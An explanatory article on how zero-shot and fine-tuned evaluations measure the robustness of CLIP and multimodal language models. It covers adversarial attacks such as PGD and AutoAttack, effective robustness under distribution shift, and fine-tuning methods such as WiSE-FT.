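# Zero-shot and fine-tuned tests of robustness in multimodal language models

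## What do zero-shot and fine-tuned tests of robustness measure?

A multimodal language model is a language model that also takes images, so it can give written answers to questions about a photograph. Its robustness is its ability to keep answering correctly when the images differ from those in its training data, or when somebody has altered them to cause mistakes. Researchers test robustness in two setups. In a zero-shot evaluation, the tester describes the task only in words, and the model gets no training on examples of it. In a fine-tuned evaluation, the model first gets further training on such examples.

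CLIP's results on pet photographs illustrate the difference. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text, and its image-reading half is part of many multimodal language models. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested it on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Given only the breed names, a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) reached 93.5% accuracy. A simple classifier trained on the dataset's labelled photographs, using the same image features, reached 95.1%. Five people who tried the test photographs without seeing any examples averaged 54%.

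Training on labelled photographs therefore made little difference for pets, but on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, training on labelled images raised the same version of CLIP from 59.9% to 98.2%. On most of the 27 datasets in the comparison, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of the trained classifier. All of these figures are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and don't measure robustness.

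### How CLIP classifies from words

CLIP has a vision encoder $\phi$, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder $\psi$, which turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training increased the similarity between the vectors of the $N$ matching image-text pairs in each batch and decreased it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs.

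To classify a pet, the tester writes one short text $t_k$ for each breed, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." (The last phrase helps because a boxer may also be an athlete.) CLIP's prediction is the breed whose text vector points in the direction closest to that of the image vector:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

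Dividing the similarities by a constant, the temperature, and passing them through a softmax turns them into probabilities. Once the tester has fixed the list of breeds, the text vectors no longer change, so the result is a linear classifier on the image vector, with weights from the text encoder. The classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on pet photographs has almost the same form, but its weights come from labelled examples. The rise from 93.5% to 95.1% is therefore a fairly clean measure of what the labels add.

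This classifier includes the answer set, which is the list of labels it can choose from, and the wording of the prompts. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 points over the bare category name, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. A zero-shot model isn't trained on the task's examples, but its developers can still check accuracy on them when making choices such as which templates to use. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which a person with a truly new task could not do.

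### How a multimodal language model takes in an image

CLIP can only choose from a list. A multimodal language model writes its answer, and to do so it joins three parts: a vision encoder $V$, a connecting layer $C$ and a language model $f$. In the notation of *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), with image $x$, text prompt $p$ and generated answer $u$, the whole system is

$$u=f_\theta\big(C_\psi(V_\omega(x)),\,p\big).$$

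The connecting layer can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that much of the robustness research uses. Its first version multiplied the image features $Z_v$ from CLIP's encoder by a single trained matrix $W$, producing vectors $H_v=WZ_v$ of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processed the image as a sequence of extra tokens, the same units it uses for text.

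Later systems keep this design but change its components. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes an image. The encoder divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, which a linear layer adapts for the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one token.

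Every step in this chain is differentiable, which matters for robustness because anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change to any pixel would affect the probability of any word in the answer. An attacker can therefore steer the text by changing only the image.

### Forms of adaptation

"Fine-tuned" covers a wide range of procedures, and they differ in how much of the model they can alter.

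The lightest adaptation after none at all uses a handful of labelled examples. With a language model the tester can simply put them in the prompt. With CLIP, researchers usually fit a small classifier to them, and here something odd happens: CLIP with no examples did about as well, on average, as a classifier fitted to four labelled images per category, so a single example per category gave worse results than none. Radford and colleagues point to ambiguity as the likely reason. A photograph of a beagle on a sofa also shows a sofa, and one picture cannot settle which of the two the label means, whereas the word "beagle" can. (The human volunteers did not have this trouble, and rose from 54% to 76% after seeing one photograph of each breed.)

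With a full training set, the same procedure gives a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on frozen features. A linear probe produced the 95.1% on pets. Full fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights and usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred the linear probe for their comparison because full fine-tuning can hide weaknesses in what the model learned beforehand. Fine-tuned robustness results call for similar care, since a high score may reflect either the pre-trained model or the tuning data.

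Small added modules fall between the linear probe and full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them; *SVIT* (2023), which tunes LLaVA on a larger set of visual instructions, uses both LoRA and full tuning of the language model. Prompt tuning instead trains part of the input. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) freezes CLIP's weights and trains the text prompt on anything from one example per category to the full training set. Evaluations of prompt-tuned models belong with the fine-tuned ones because the task's data has shaped the classifier, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

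Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a broad mixture of tasks phrased as requests, and it is how most multimodal language models learn to follow directions. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes LLaVA's two training stages. The developers first trained only the connecting matrix, on images with captions, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on instructions about images. They kept CLIP's encoder frozen throughout. Qwen2.5-VL's developers instead trained all three parts together on visual question answering, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Both models have therefore had a lot of practice answering questions about photographs before any "zero-shot" test on such questions. "Zero-shot" means only that they had no further training for that particular test.

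### Three kinds of change to an image

Tests of robustness to distribution shift measure a model's ordinary accuracy on images from a different source, with no attacker involved. For a model tuned on ImageNet photographs, the new images might be sketches of the same objects, or household items in unusual positions. Researchers often also report effective robustness, which is accuracy on the new images beyond what the model's score on the reference data predicts.

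Corruption tests degrade existing test images using a fixed procedure, such as adding blur or digital noise. The procedure does not depend on the model being tested. Blur can change pixel values a lot and still leave a pet recognisable to both people and models.

In a worst-case test, an attacker looks for the change to a particular image that most harms a particular model's performance on it, within a set limit. The limit is usually so tight that a person would see no difference between the original image and the changed one.

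Robustness to one kind of change in the test data is weak evidence of robustness to another. Radford and colleagues cite a study of ImageNet models by Taori and colleagues, who found that several techniques improved accuracy on artificially altered images but often brought no consistent gain on naturally different ones. A claim that a model is robust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of change the test involved.

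### How researchers measure the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter them within the limit. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a classifier $f$,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the prediction is right and zero otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts as a failure if even one allowed alteration makes the prediction wrong. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files store them in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to four steps.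 With a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Testers cannot try every possible $\delta$, so they run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The published figure is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the field has no agreed definition of a successful attack. They define an attack as successful when the output on the altered input differs from the output on the original. Read literally, this would count a model that writes free text as failing if it harmlessly reworded a correct caption.

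The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the original image or a random point near it, computes how the model's loss (a measure of its error) responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result exceeds the budget, a projection $P$ pulls it back to the nearest permitted image:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

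The attack repeats this for a set number of steps, and "PGD-10" means ten of them.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD can fail without anyone noticing. One cause is the fixed step size. The results depend heavily on it, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck however many steps it takes. Another cause is the standard loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The model then appears robust on that image, although a different attack might fool it easily.

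Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at planned points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of APGD with different loss functions, and one of those functions avoids the overconfidence problem. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries to the model instead of using gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and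 for 13 of them it measured robust accuracy more than 10 points lower than reported. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller CLIP (ViT-B/32) on the Oxford-IIIT Pets photographs with a budget of just 1/255. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 1.0% under PGD-10 and to zero under AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR, a version of CLIP with extra training against attacks, kept 73.3% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 0.06% under AutoAttack, with the same photographs and budget. Nearly every image could be changed within that budget to make TGA-ZSR misclassify it, but PGD-10 failed to find such a change for most of them.

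### What "zero-shot adversarial robustness" usually means

In the literature, a zero-shot test of robustness does not mean measuring the robust accuracy of a model without fine-tuning, though that is an obvious reading. The original CLIP's robust accuracy on pets is about zero, so there would be little to study.

The zero-shot test of adversarial robustness goes back to Mao and colleagues (2022), who adapted CLIP on a small set of altered training images and then tested it on other datasets in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. They first carry out adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset, such as TinyImageNet, which means training the model further on images that an attack has altered. They then attack the tuned model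 on many other datasets and record its accuracy. The test is called "zero-shot" because the model has not been trained on those other datasets, even though fine-tuning has changed its weights.

The first phase uses a proxy dataset, often ImageNet, to stand in for later tasks that the developer doesn't know yet. Xing and colleagues tuned a model on ImageNet with TeCoA, Mao and colleagues' method, and then tested it on a pets dataset that was not used in the tuning. It scored 82.0% on clean images, 61.2% under PGD-10 and 60.0% under AutoAttack. Compared with the original CLIP, its clean accuracy was about five points lower and its robust accuracy about sixty points higher.

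The procedure remains standard. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) follows the TeCoA training protocol, with a light setting of two PGD steps at 1/255 and a stronger one of ten steps at 2/255. It then tests the trained model against attacks including 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

Some work uses "zero-shot robustness" for models without adversarial fine-tuning. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and perturbs each input image to counteract a possible attack. *TAPT* (2024) adjusts prompts separately for each test image, without using labels. Both methods defend the model at test time, so their scores measure something different from those of TeCoA, which uses adversarial fine-tuning, even when a results table lists them in the same column.

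A tuned encoder can also be used in a larger system. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP's vision encoder on ImageNet images, without labels, to give nearly the same vector for an attacked image as the original encoder gave for the clean one. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA, keeping the connecting layer and language model fixed, and did no training for the captioning and question-answering tasks in the test. Their LLaVA is therefore zero-shot for those tasks, although its encoder was fine-tuned against the attack.

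### Three questions to ask of any result

Since the labels are so unreliable, it is safer to ask whether anyone changed the model's weights, on what data, and whether the test uses the same categories and task as that data. Here are the answers for five of the cases above.

| Test | Did anyone change the weights? | On what data? | Same categories and task in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on pets, from breed names | No | None after pre-training | No tuning data to compare |
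| CLIP on pets, with a linear probe | Only in the added classifier | Labelled pet photographs | Same categories, same task |
| CLIP with a trained text prompt | No, only the prompt | Labelled images from the task | Same categories, same task |
| TeCoA on pets | Yes, in the vision encoder | Attacked ImageNet images | Same task, partly shared categories |
| LLaVA with Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder | Yes, in the vision encoder | Attacked ImageNet images, no labels | Different task |

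The entry for Oxford-IIIT Pets is "partly shared" because ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many dog breeds. A model that has learned to resist attacks on ImageNet's beagles has an advantage on the beagles in Oxford-IIIT Pets, even though it has never trained on that dataset.

An average robustness score can mix zero-shot and fine-tuned results. Mao and colleagues report a mean gain of more than 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets, but they tuned on ImageNet, so one of the sixteen results is a fine-tuned evaluation. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision* (2025) also tunes CLIP on ImageNet's training images and tests it on ImageNet's validation images and 14 other datasets. To get the zero-shot average, a reader has to leave out the ImageNet result.

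## How does fine-tuning change accuracy under distribution shift?

In most published experiments, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it much better at classifying ImageNet photographs and somewhat worse at classifying paintings, sketches and unusual photographs of the same things. The average drop in accuracy ranges from less than one percentage point to more than five. On some other tasks, fine-tuning raises accuracy on shifted images. The results differ partly because researchers measure robustness in different ways.

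### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on sketches too. If a new model beats an old one by five points on photographs and two points on sketches, it is a better classifier, but it may not cope any better with the change of style. Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate the two. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, define it for a model $f$ as

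$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is accuracy on the reference data, here ImageNet's own test photographs, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}$ is accuracy on the shifted data. The function $\beta$ gives a model's expected shifted accuracy based on its reference accuracy.

To fit $\beta$, researchers collect many models trained only on the reference data, measure both accuracies for each, and draw a line through the points. The points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies have gone through the logit transformation, $\mathrm{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. (Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, and on the logit scale it is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.) With slope $m$ and intercept $c$ from the fit,

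$$\beta(a)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(m\,\mathrm{logit}(a)+c\big).$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. According to Wortsman and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was the first method to score well above the line consistently across the main ImageNet shifts.

Effective robustness can fall even when a model gets no worse on shifted images. In a hypothetical example, the line predicts 45% accuracy on shifted images for a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, and 58% for a model with 85%. If fine-tuning raises a model's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 85% but leaves its shifted accuracy at 73%, its effective robustness drops from 28 points to 15. "Fine-tuning reduces robustness" can therefore mean that the model makes more mistakes on shifted images, or only that it has improved less on them than the line predicts.

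### Zero-shot CLIP and a ResNet with the same ImageNet accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, so $\beta$ is the same for both, and the difference in their shifted accuracy equals the difference in their effective robustness.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
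|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected much as ImageNet's were | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is partly an artefact of how the dataset was built. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network, so it was bound to do badly. Without ImageNet-A, the average difference falls from 41 points to 33, which is still large for two models with identical scores on the standard test. Copies of test images in CLIP's training data probably don't explain the difference, since Radford and colleagues found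 that such overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

### Training a classifier on ImageNet

Zero-shot CLIP has seen far more varied images than a ResNet, learned from text, and was not trained on ImageNet. To begin separating the effects of these differences, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder fixed and trained a linear probe on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that Radford and colleagues equate to about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy fell on four of the shifted datasets: ImageNet-R (by 4.7 points), ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). It barely changed on two sets of video frames. It rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, by 5.8 points, and that dataset's creators had closely followed ImageNet's original procedure. Across all seven shifted datasets, accuracy fell by an average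 of about one point.

When OpenAI announced *CLIP* on its website, it presented this experiment as a check on a "cheating hypothesis", which holds that models may do well on a benchmark because they have trained for it, like a student who prepares only with past exam papers. Radford and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, where they asked whether the gain came from correlations that hold only in ImageNet and wrote that they had no confident answer. The ImageNetV2 result shows that the classifier learned something real, because those photographs were new, but what it learned seems to apply mainly to photographs collected the way ImageNet's were.

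Radford and colleagues also trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per category, to cover the range between zero-shot CLIP and the fully trained classifier. Effective robustness started high and shrank as the number of images grew, until it was mostly gone with the full training set. With 16 images per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on the shifted datasets. The two classifiers used the same encoder and had the same ImageNet accuracy, so the difference on the shifted datasets must come from their weights, which were derived from category names in one case and from ImageNet photographs in the other.

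Those few-shot classifiers discarded the category names altogether, which turns out to be avoidable. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat a category's name as a stand-in for some number $\kappa$ of labelled images. If $\bar{x}$ is the average feature vector of $n$ labelled images and $t$ is the vector of the name, their estimate of the category's centre is

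$$\hat m=\frac{n\bar x+\kappa t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how widely a category's images scatter around the centre and $\tau^2$ how far the name tends to fall from it. For CLIP, they found that $\kappa=4$ works best. With 16 labelled images the name therefore has a fifth of the weight, and with the thousand or more per category in ImageNet's training set it has almost none.

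Bensaid and colleagues built a linear classifier on this principle and trained it on 16 ImageNet images per category. With features from CLIP ViT-B/16, it reached 72.1% on ImageNet and an average of 58.5% on four shifted datasets. The zero-shot model scored 66.7% and 57.2% in the same comparison, so training on a few labelled images need not reduce accuracy under shift.

The gain under distribution shift is too small to rely on, though. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports higher zero-shot scores for the same version of CLIP, with 68.3% on ImageNet and an average of 59.5% on those four datasets. Against the 59.5% baseline, the gain of just over a point becomes a loss of one point. Different prompt wording probably explains the difference.

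### Full fine-tuning

Training the encoder along with the classifier usually raises ImageNet accuracy slightly more than training a linear classifier alone, but it lowers accuracy under distribution shift much more. For the large CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues studied, training a linear classifier raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 85.2% and lowered the average over the five shifted datasets in the table above from 73.4% to 72.6%. Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered the shifted average to 68.6%.

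Kim and colleagues report a similar pattern for ViT-B/16. Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 80.7% but lowered average accuracy on the same five datasets from 58.4% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on ImageNetV2 but fell by 3.2 points on sketches, 4.9 on ObjectNet, 13.6 on ImageNet-R and 14.9 on ImageNet-A.

The size of these losses can vary between fine-tuned versions of the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same version of CLIP after ordinary full fine-tuning. That model averages 59.1% over four shifted datasets, compared with 59.5% for the zero-shot model. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned model averages 53.7% on the same four datasets, although the two fine-tuned models differ by just 0.6 points on ImageNet.

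Training settings can produce differences of this size. When Wortsman and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) at two learning rates a factor of ten apart, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points and accuracy under distribution shift differed by up to 8. Raising the learning rate from a very small value to a moderate one increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under shift by 8. A developer who chooses settings by ImageNet accuracy, as most would, would not see these changes under shift. A fine-tuned score therefore depends on the training settings as well as the model, so comparing two fine-tuned models requires results from more than one set of settings.

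### Why accuracy under shift falls

Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed feature distortion as one cause. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, full fine-tuning improves accuracy on the tuning data but can distort what the model learned in pre-training.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Let an encoder be a matrix $B$ and the classifier on top a vector $v$, so that the prediction for an input $x$ is $v^\top Bx$. With a squared-error loss (halved for convenience), one training step of size $\eta$ on an example with label $y$ changes the encoder by

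$$\Delta B=-\eta\,\big(v^\top Bx-y\big)\,v\,x^\top.$$

If a new input $z$ is orthogonal to the training example $x$ ($x^\top z=0$), then $\Delta B\,z=0$ and fine-tuning doesn't change the features of $z$. It does change the features of the training examples, and the classifier $v$ adjusts to those changes. As a result, the weights applied to $z$ suit features that $z$ doesn't have. The same mismatch can arise to a lesser degree in real networks, even though they are not linear and a sketch of a banana does share something with a photograph of one.

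The change in $B$ is proportional to the prediction error, $v^\top Bx-y$. A classifier that starts with random weights makes large errors, so training changes the features a lot. Kumar and colleagues therefore fitted the linear classifier first, with the encoder frozen, and then trained both together. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, this two-step method reached 81.7% on ImageNet and averaged 60.3% over the five shifted datasets, 7.5 points better than ordinary fine-tuning and slightly above the zero-shot model.

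However, a bad starting classifier can't fully explain the lost accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning from CLIP's text-derived classifier, which was already good, and still lost nearly five points under shift. In Radford and colleagues' experiment, the encoder never changed, so the losses must come from the new classifier weights rather than from feature distortion.

Morelli and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes CLIP's features. They compared the feature vectors before and after using centred kernel alignment, a score that equals one when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement apart from rotation and overall scale. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score was 0.40. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP, a network that breaks each feature vector into a few recognisable components such as "ladder" or "red paint". After fine-tuning,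 only 19% of the original components still appeared.

That 19% may overstate how much information fine-tuning destroyed. The autoencoder learned its components from the old vectors and did worse on the new ones than a guess of zero would have, so the new vectors may still hold information in a form it can't detect. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Morelli and colleagues added a simple penalty for moving the features away from their original positions. ImageNet accuracy reached 82.8%, higher than without the penalty, and average accuracy under distribution shift rose from 59.1% to 64.5%. Most of the movement in ordinary fine-tuning was evidently unnecessary for ImageNet accuracy.

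Other researchers have studied where the robustness comes from. Fang and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP-type model on nearly half a million ImageNet photographs with their original text from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The model had language supervision and CLIP's training objective but no effective robustness. In the reverse experiment, an ordinary classifier trained on a large and varied set of Flickr photographs was robust. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) treat this work as establishing that the quality and diversity of the pre-training data are the root cause of robustness.

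A zero-shot test doesn't by itself make a model look robust, because the model trained on captioned ImageNet photographs did badly when tested zero-shot. The result also suggests that fine-tuning does harm because long training on ImageNet alone replaces some of what the model learned from varied images with what works on a narrow set. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models with five different architectures and found that effective robustness fell but remained significant for almost all of the pre-training datasets. Radford and colleagues had found almost none left, although they averaged over seven shifted datasets instead of five.

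### Averaging the weights

If the zero-shot model is good on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, combining them is an obvious thing to try. The method of Wortsman and colleagues, WiSE-FT, does it in the simplest way imaginable. It takes the zero-shot model's weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned model's weights $\theta_1$, and averages them number by number:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

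The result is a single model of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute. With $\alpha=0.5$, the large CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet, compared with 86.2% for the fully fine-tuned model. It averaged 76.9% on the five shifted datasets, compared with 73.4% for the zero-shot model, and beat the zero-shot model on each one.

When only the linear classifier has changed, it's easy to see what the averaging does. For image features $g$ and classifier weights $W_0$ and $W_1$,

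$$g^\top\big((1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big)=(1-\alpha)\,g^\top W_0+\alpha\,g^\top W_1,$$

so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet. On each kind of image, the model that is more often right therefore tends to win the disagreements.

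This algebra no longer holds when the encoder changes too, because a neural network is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives a model no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because fine-tuning starts at $\theta_0$ and apparently stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line to $\theta_1$. Wortsman and colleagues observed this on ImageNet and all five shifted datasets but did not explain why it happens.

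Later methods have improved on WiSE-FT only modestly. SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, uses the sparse autoencoder during training to penalise components that the original model did not use for an image. R-Adapter, from Kim and colleagues, trains small added modules, randomly switches them off during training, and scales down their effect at the end. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over the four shifted datasets both groups tested (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A).

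| Model | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, in Kim and colleagues | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, in Morelli and colleagues | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Linear classifier first, then full fine-tuning | 81.7% | 60.9% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |
| R-Adapter | 82.0% | 66.0% |

In Morelli and colleagues' analysis, WiSE-FT preserved 43% of the original components and SAE-FT preserved 78%, yet the two methods have nearly the same accuracy under distribution shift. Keeping the features close to the originals helps, but preserving more of them does not seem to raise accuracy proportionally.

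### Tasks on which zero-shot CLIP is poor

Zero-shot CLIP starts out strong on ImageNet, whose categories are everyday things that people often photograph and describe online. Morelli and colleagues also tested two specialised datasets on which it starts out weaker, iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras) and FMoW (satellite images). Full fine-tuning greatly improved performance under shift on both. On iWildCam, the F1 score, which balances missed animals against false identifications, rose from 11.0 to 35.6. On FMoW, accuracy for the worst-performing group of images rose from 18.7% to 40.2%.

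WiSE-FT is less useful on tasks that the zero-shot model can hardly do, since half of the average comes from that model. With $\alpha=0.5$, it scored 30.8 on the shifted iWildCam images, about five points below plain fine-tuning, and even the best value of $\alpha$ scored lower than plain fine-tuning. On FMoW, it matched plain fine-tuning under shift but scored seven points lower on the unshifted images. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) likewise reports that weight averaging helped on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but made results worse on iWildCam.

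Wortsman and colleagues, also using $\alpha=0.5$, had found the opposite in 2021, with gains over plain fine-tuning of 6.2 points on iWildCam and 3.5 on FMoW. They used a considerably larger CLIP model than Morelli and colleagues, which may explain the difference. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ is a sensible default for everyday categories but risky for specialised images, where a developer would want some shifted data to choose $\alpha$.

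### Is the baseline fair?

The line $\beta$ comes from models trained on ImageNet and takes ImageNet accuracy as its input. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same source as a ResNet's training data but not zero-shot CLIP's, so ImageNet is already a kind of shifted test for CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the usual term "in-distribution" for this reason. A CLIP model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet might be considerably more accurate on images like those it trained on, and the formula doesn't account for that.

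According to Crabbé and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured effective robustness using YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, as a reference dataset in addition to ImageNet. With both in the baseline, none of the models they examined, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. CLIP's large effective robustness therefore describes how it compares with ImageNet-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy, and is weaker evidence that it handles unfamiliar images in general.

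The objection weakens the case for reading every fall in effective robustness as damage, because some of that fall comes from the model's ImageNet score rising to match its abilities elsewhere. It does not affect the raw scores. Zero-shot CLIP classifies 89% of ImageNet-R correctly and a ResNet-101 only 38%, a difference that matters to anyone who needs to recognise paintings, whatever the baseline. The before-and-after results also hold, since a fall from 58.4% to 52.8% on the same images does not depend on $\beta$.

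### Newer encoders and multimodal language models

Most of the results so far concern the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021, and much of the recent work still uses them. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. Accuracy there rose from 63.4% to 74.9%, while the average over the paper's shifted datasets fell from 57.4% to 56.6%. Older findings also showed a drop under shift, but this one was less than one point. WiSE-FT avoided it, reaching 58.1% under shift, but its ImageNet accuracy was 70.2%, nearly five points below plain fine-tuning. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the same encoder lost 4.5 points under shift after full fine-tuning, and WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning on ImageNet as well as under shift.

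Stronger encoders start from much higher accuracy. Bensaid and colleagues applied their 16-image classifier to PE-Core-L, a newer and larger image-text encoder from Meta, and got 84.7% on ImageNet and an average of 82.8% on four shifted datasets, compared with 72.1% and 58.5% for CLIP ViT-B/16. PE-Core-L's accuracy drops so little partly because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are scored over 200 categories instead of 1,000. Its size also helps, since a version of PE-Core comparable in size to ViT-B/16 scored 79.7% and 70.3%. Google's SigLIP, which is also newer than CLIP, beat it by six points on ImageNet in this test but was slightly worse on ImageNet-A.

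These scores were all measured after tuning, so without matching zero-shot scores they can't show whether tuning lowered the newer encoders' accuracy under distribution shift. One result does resemble the older pattern. Adding features from DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text, raised PE-Core-L's ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered its accuracy on all four shifted datasets.

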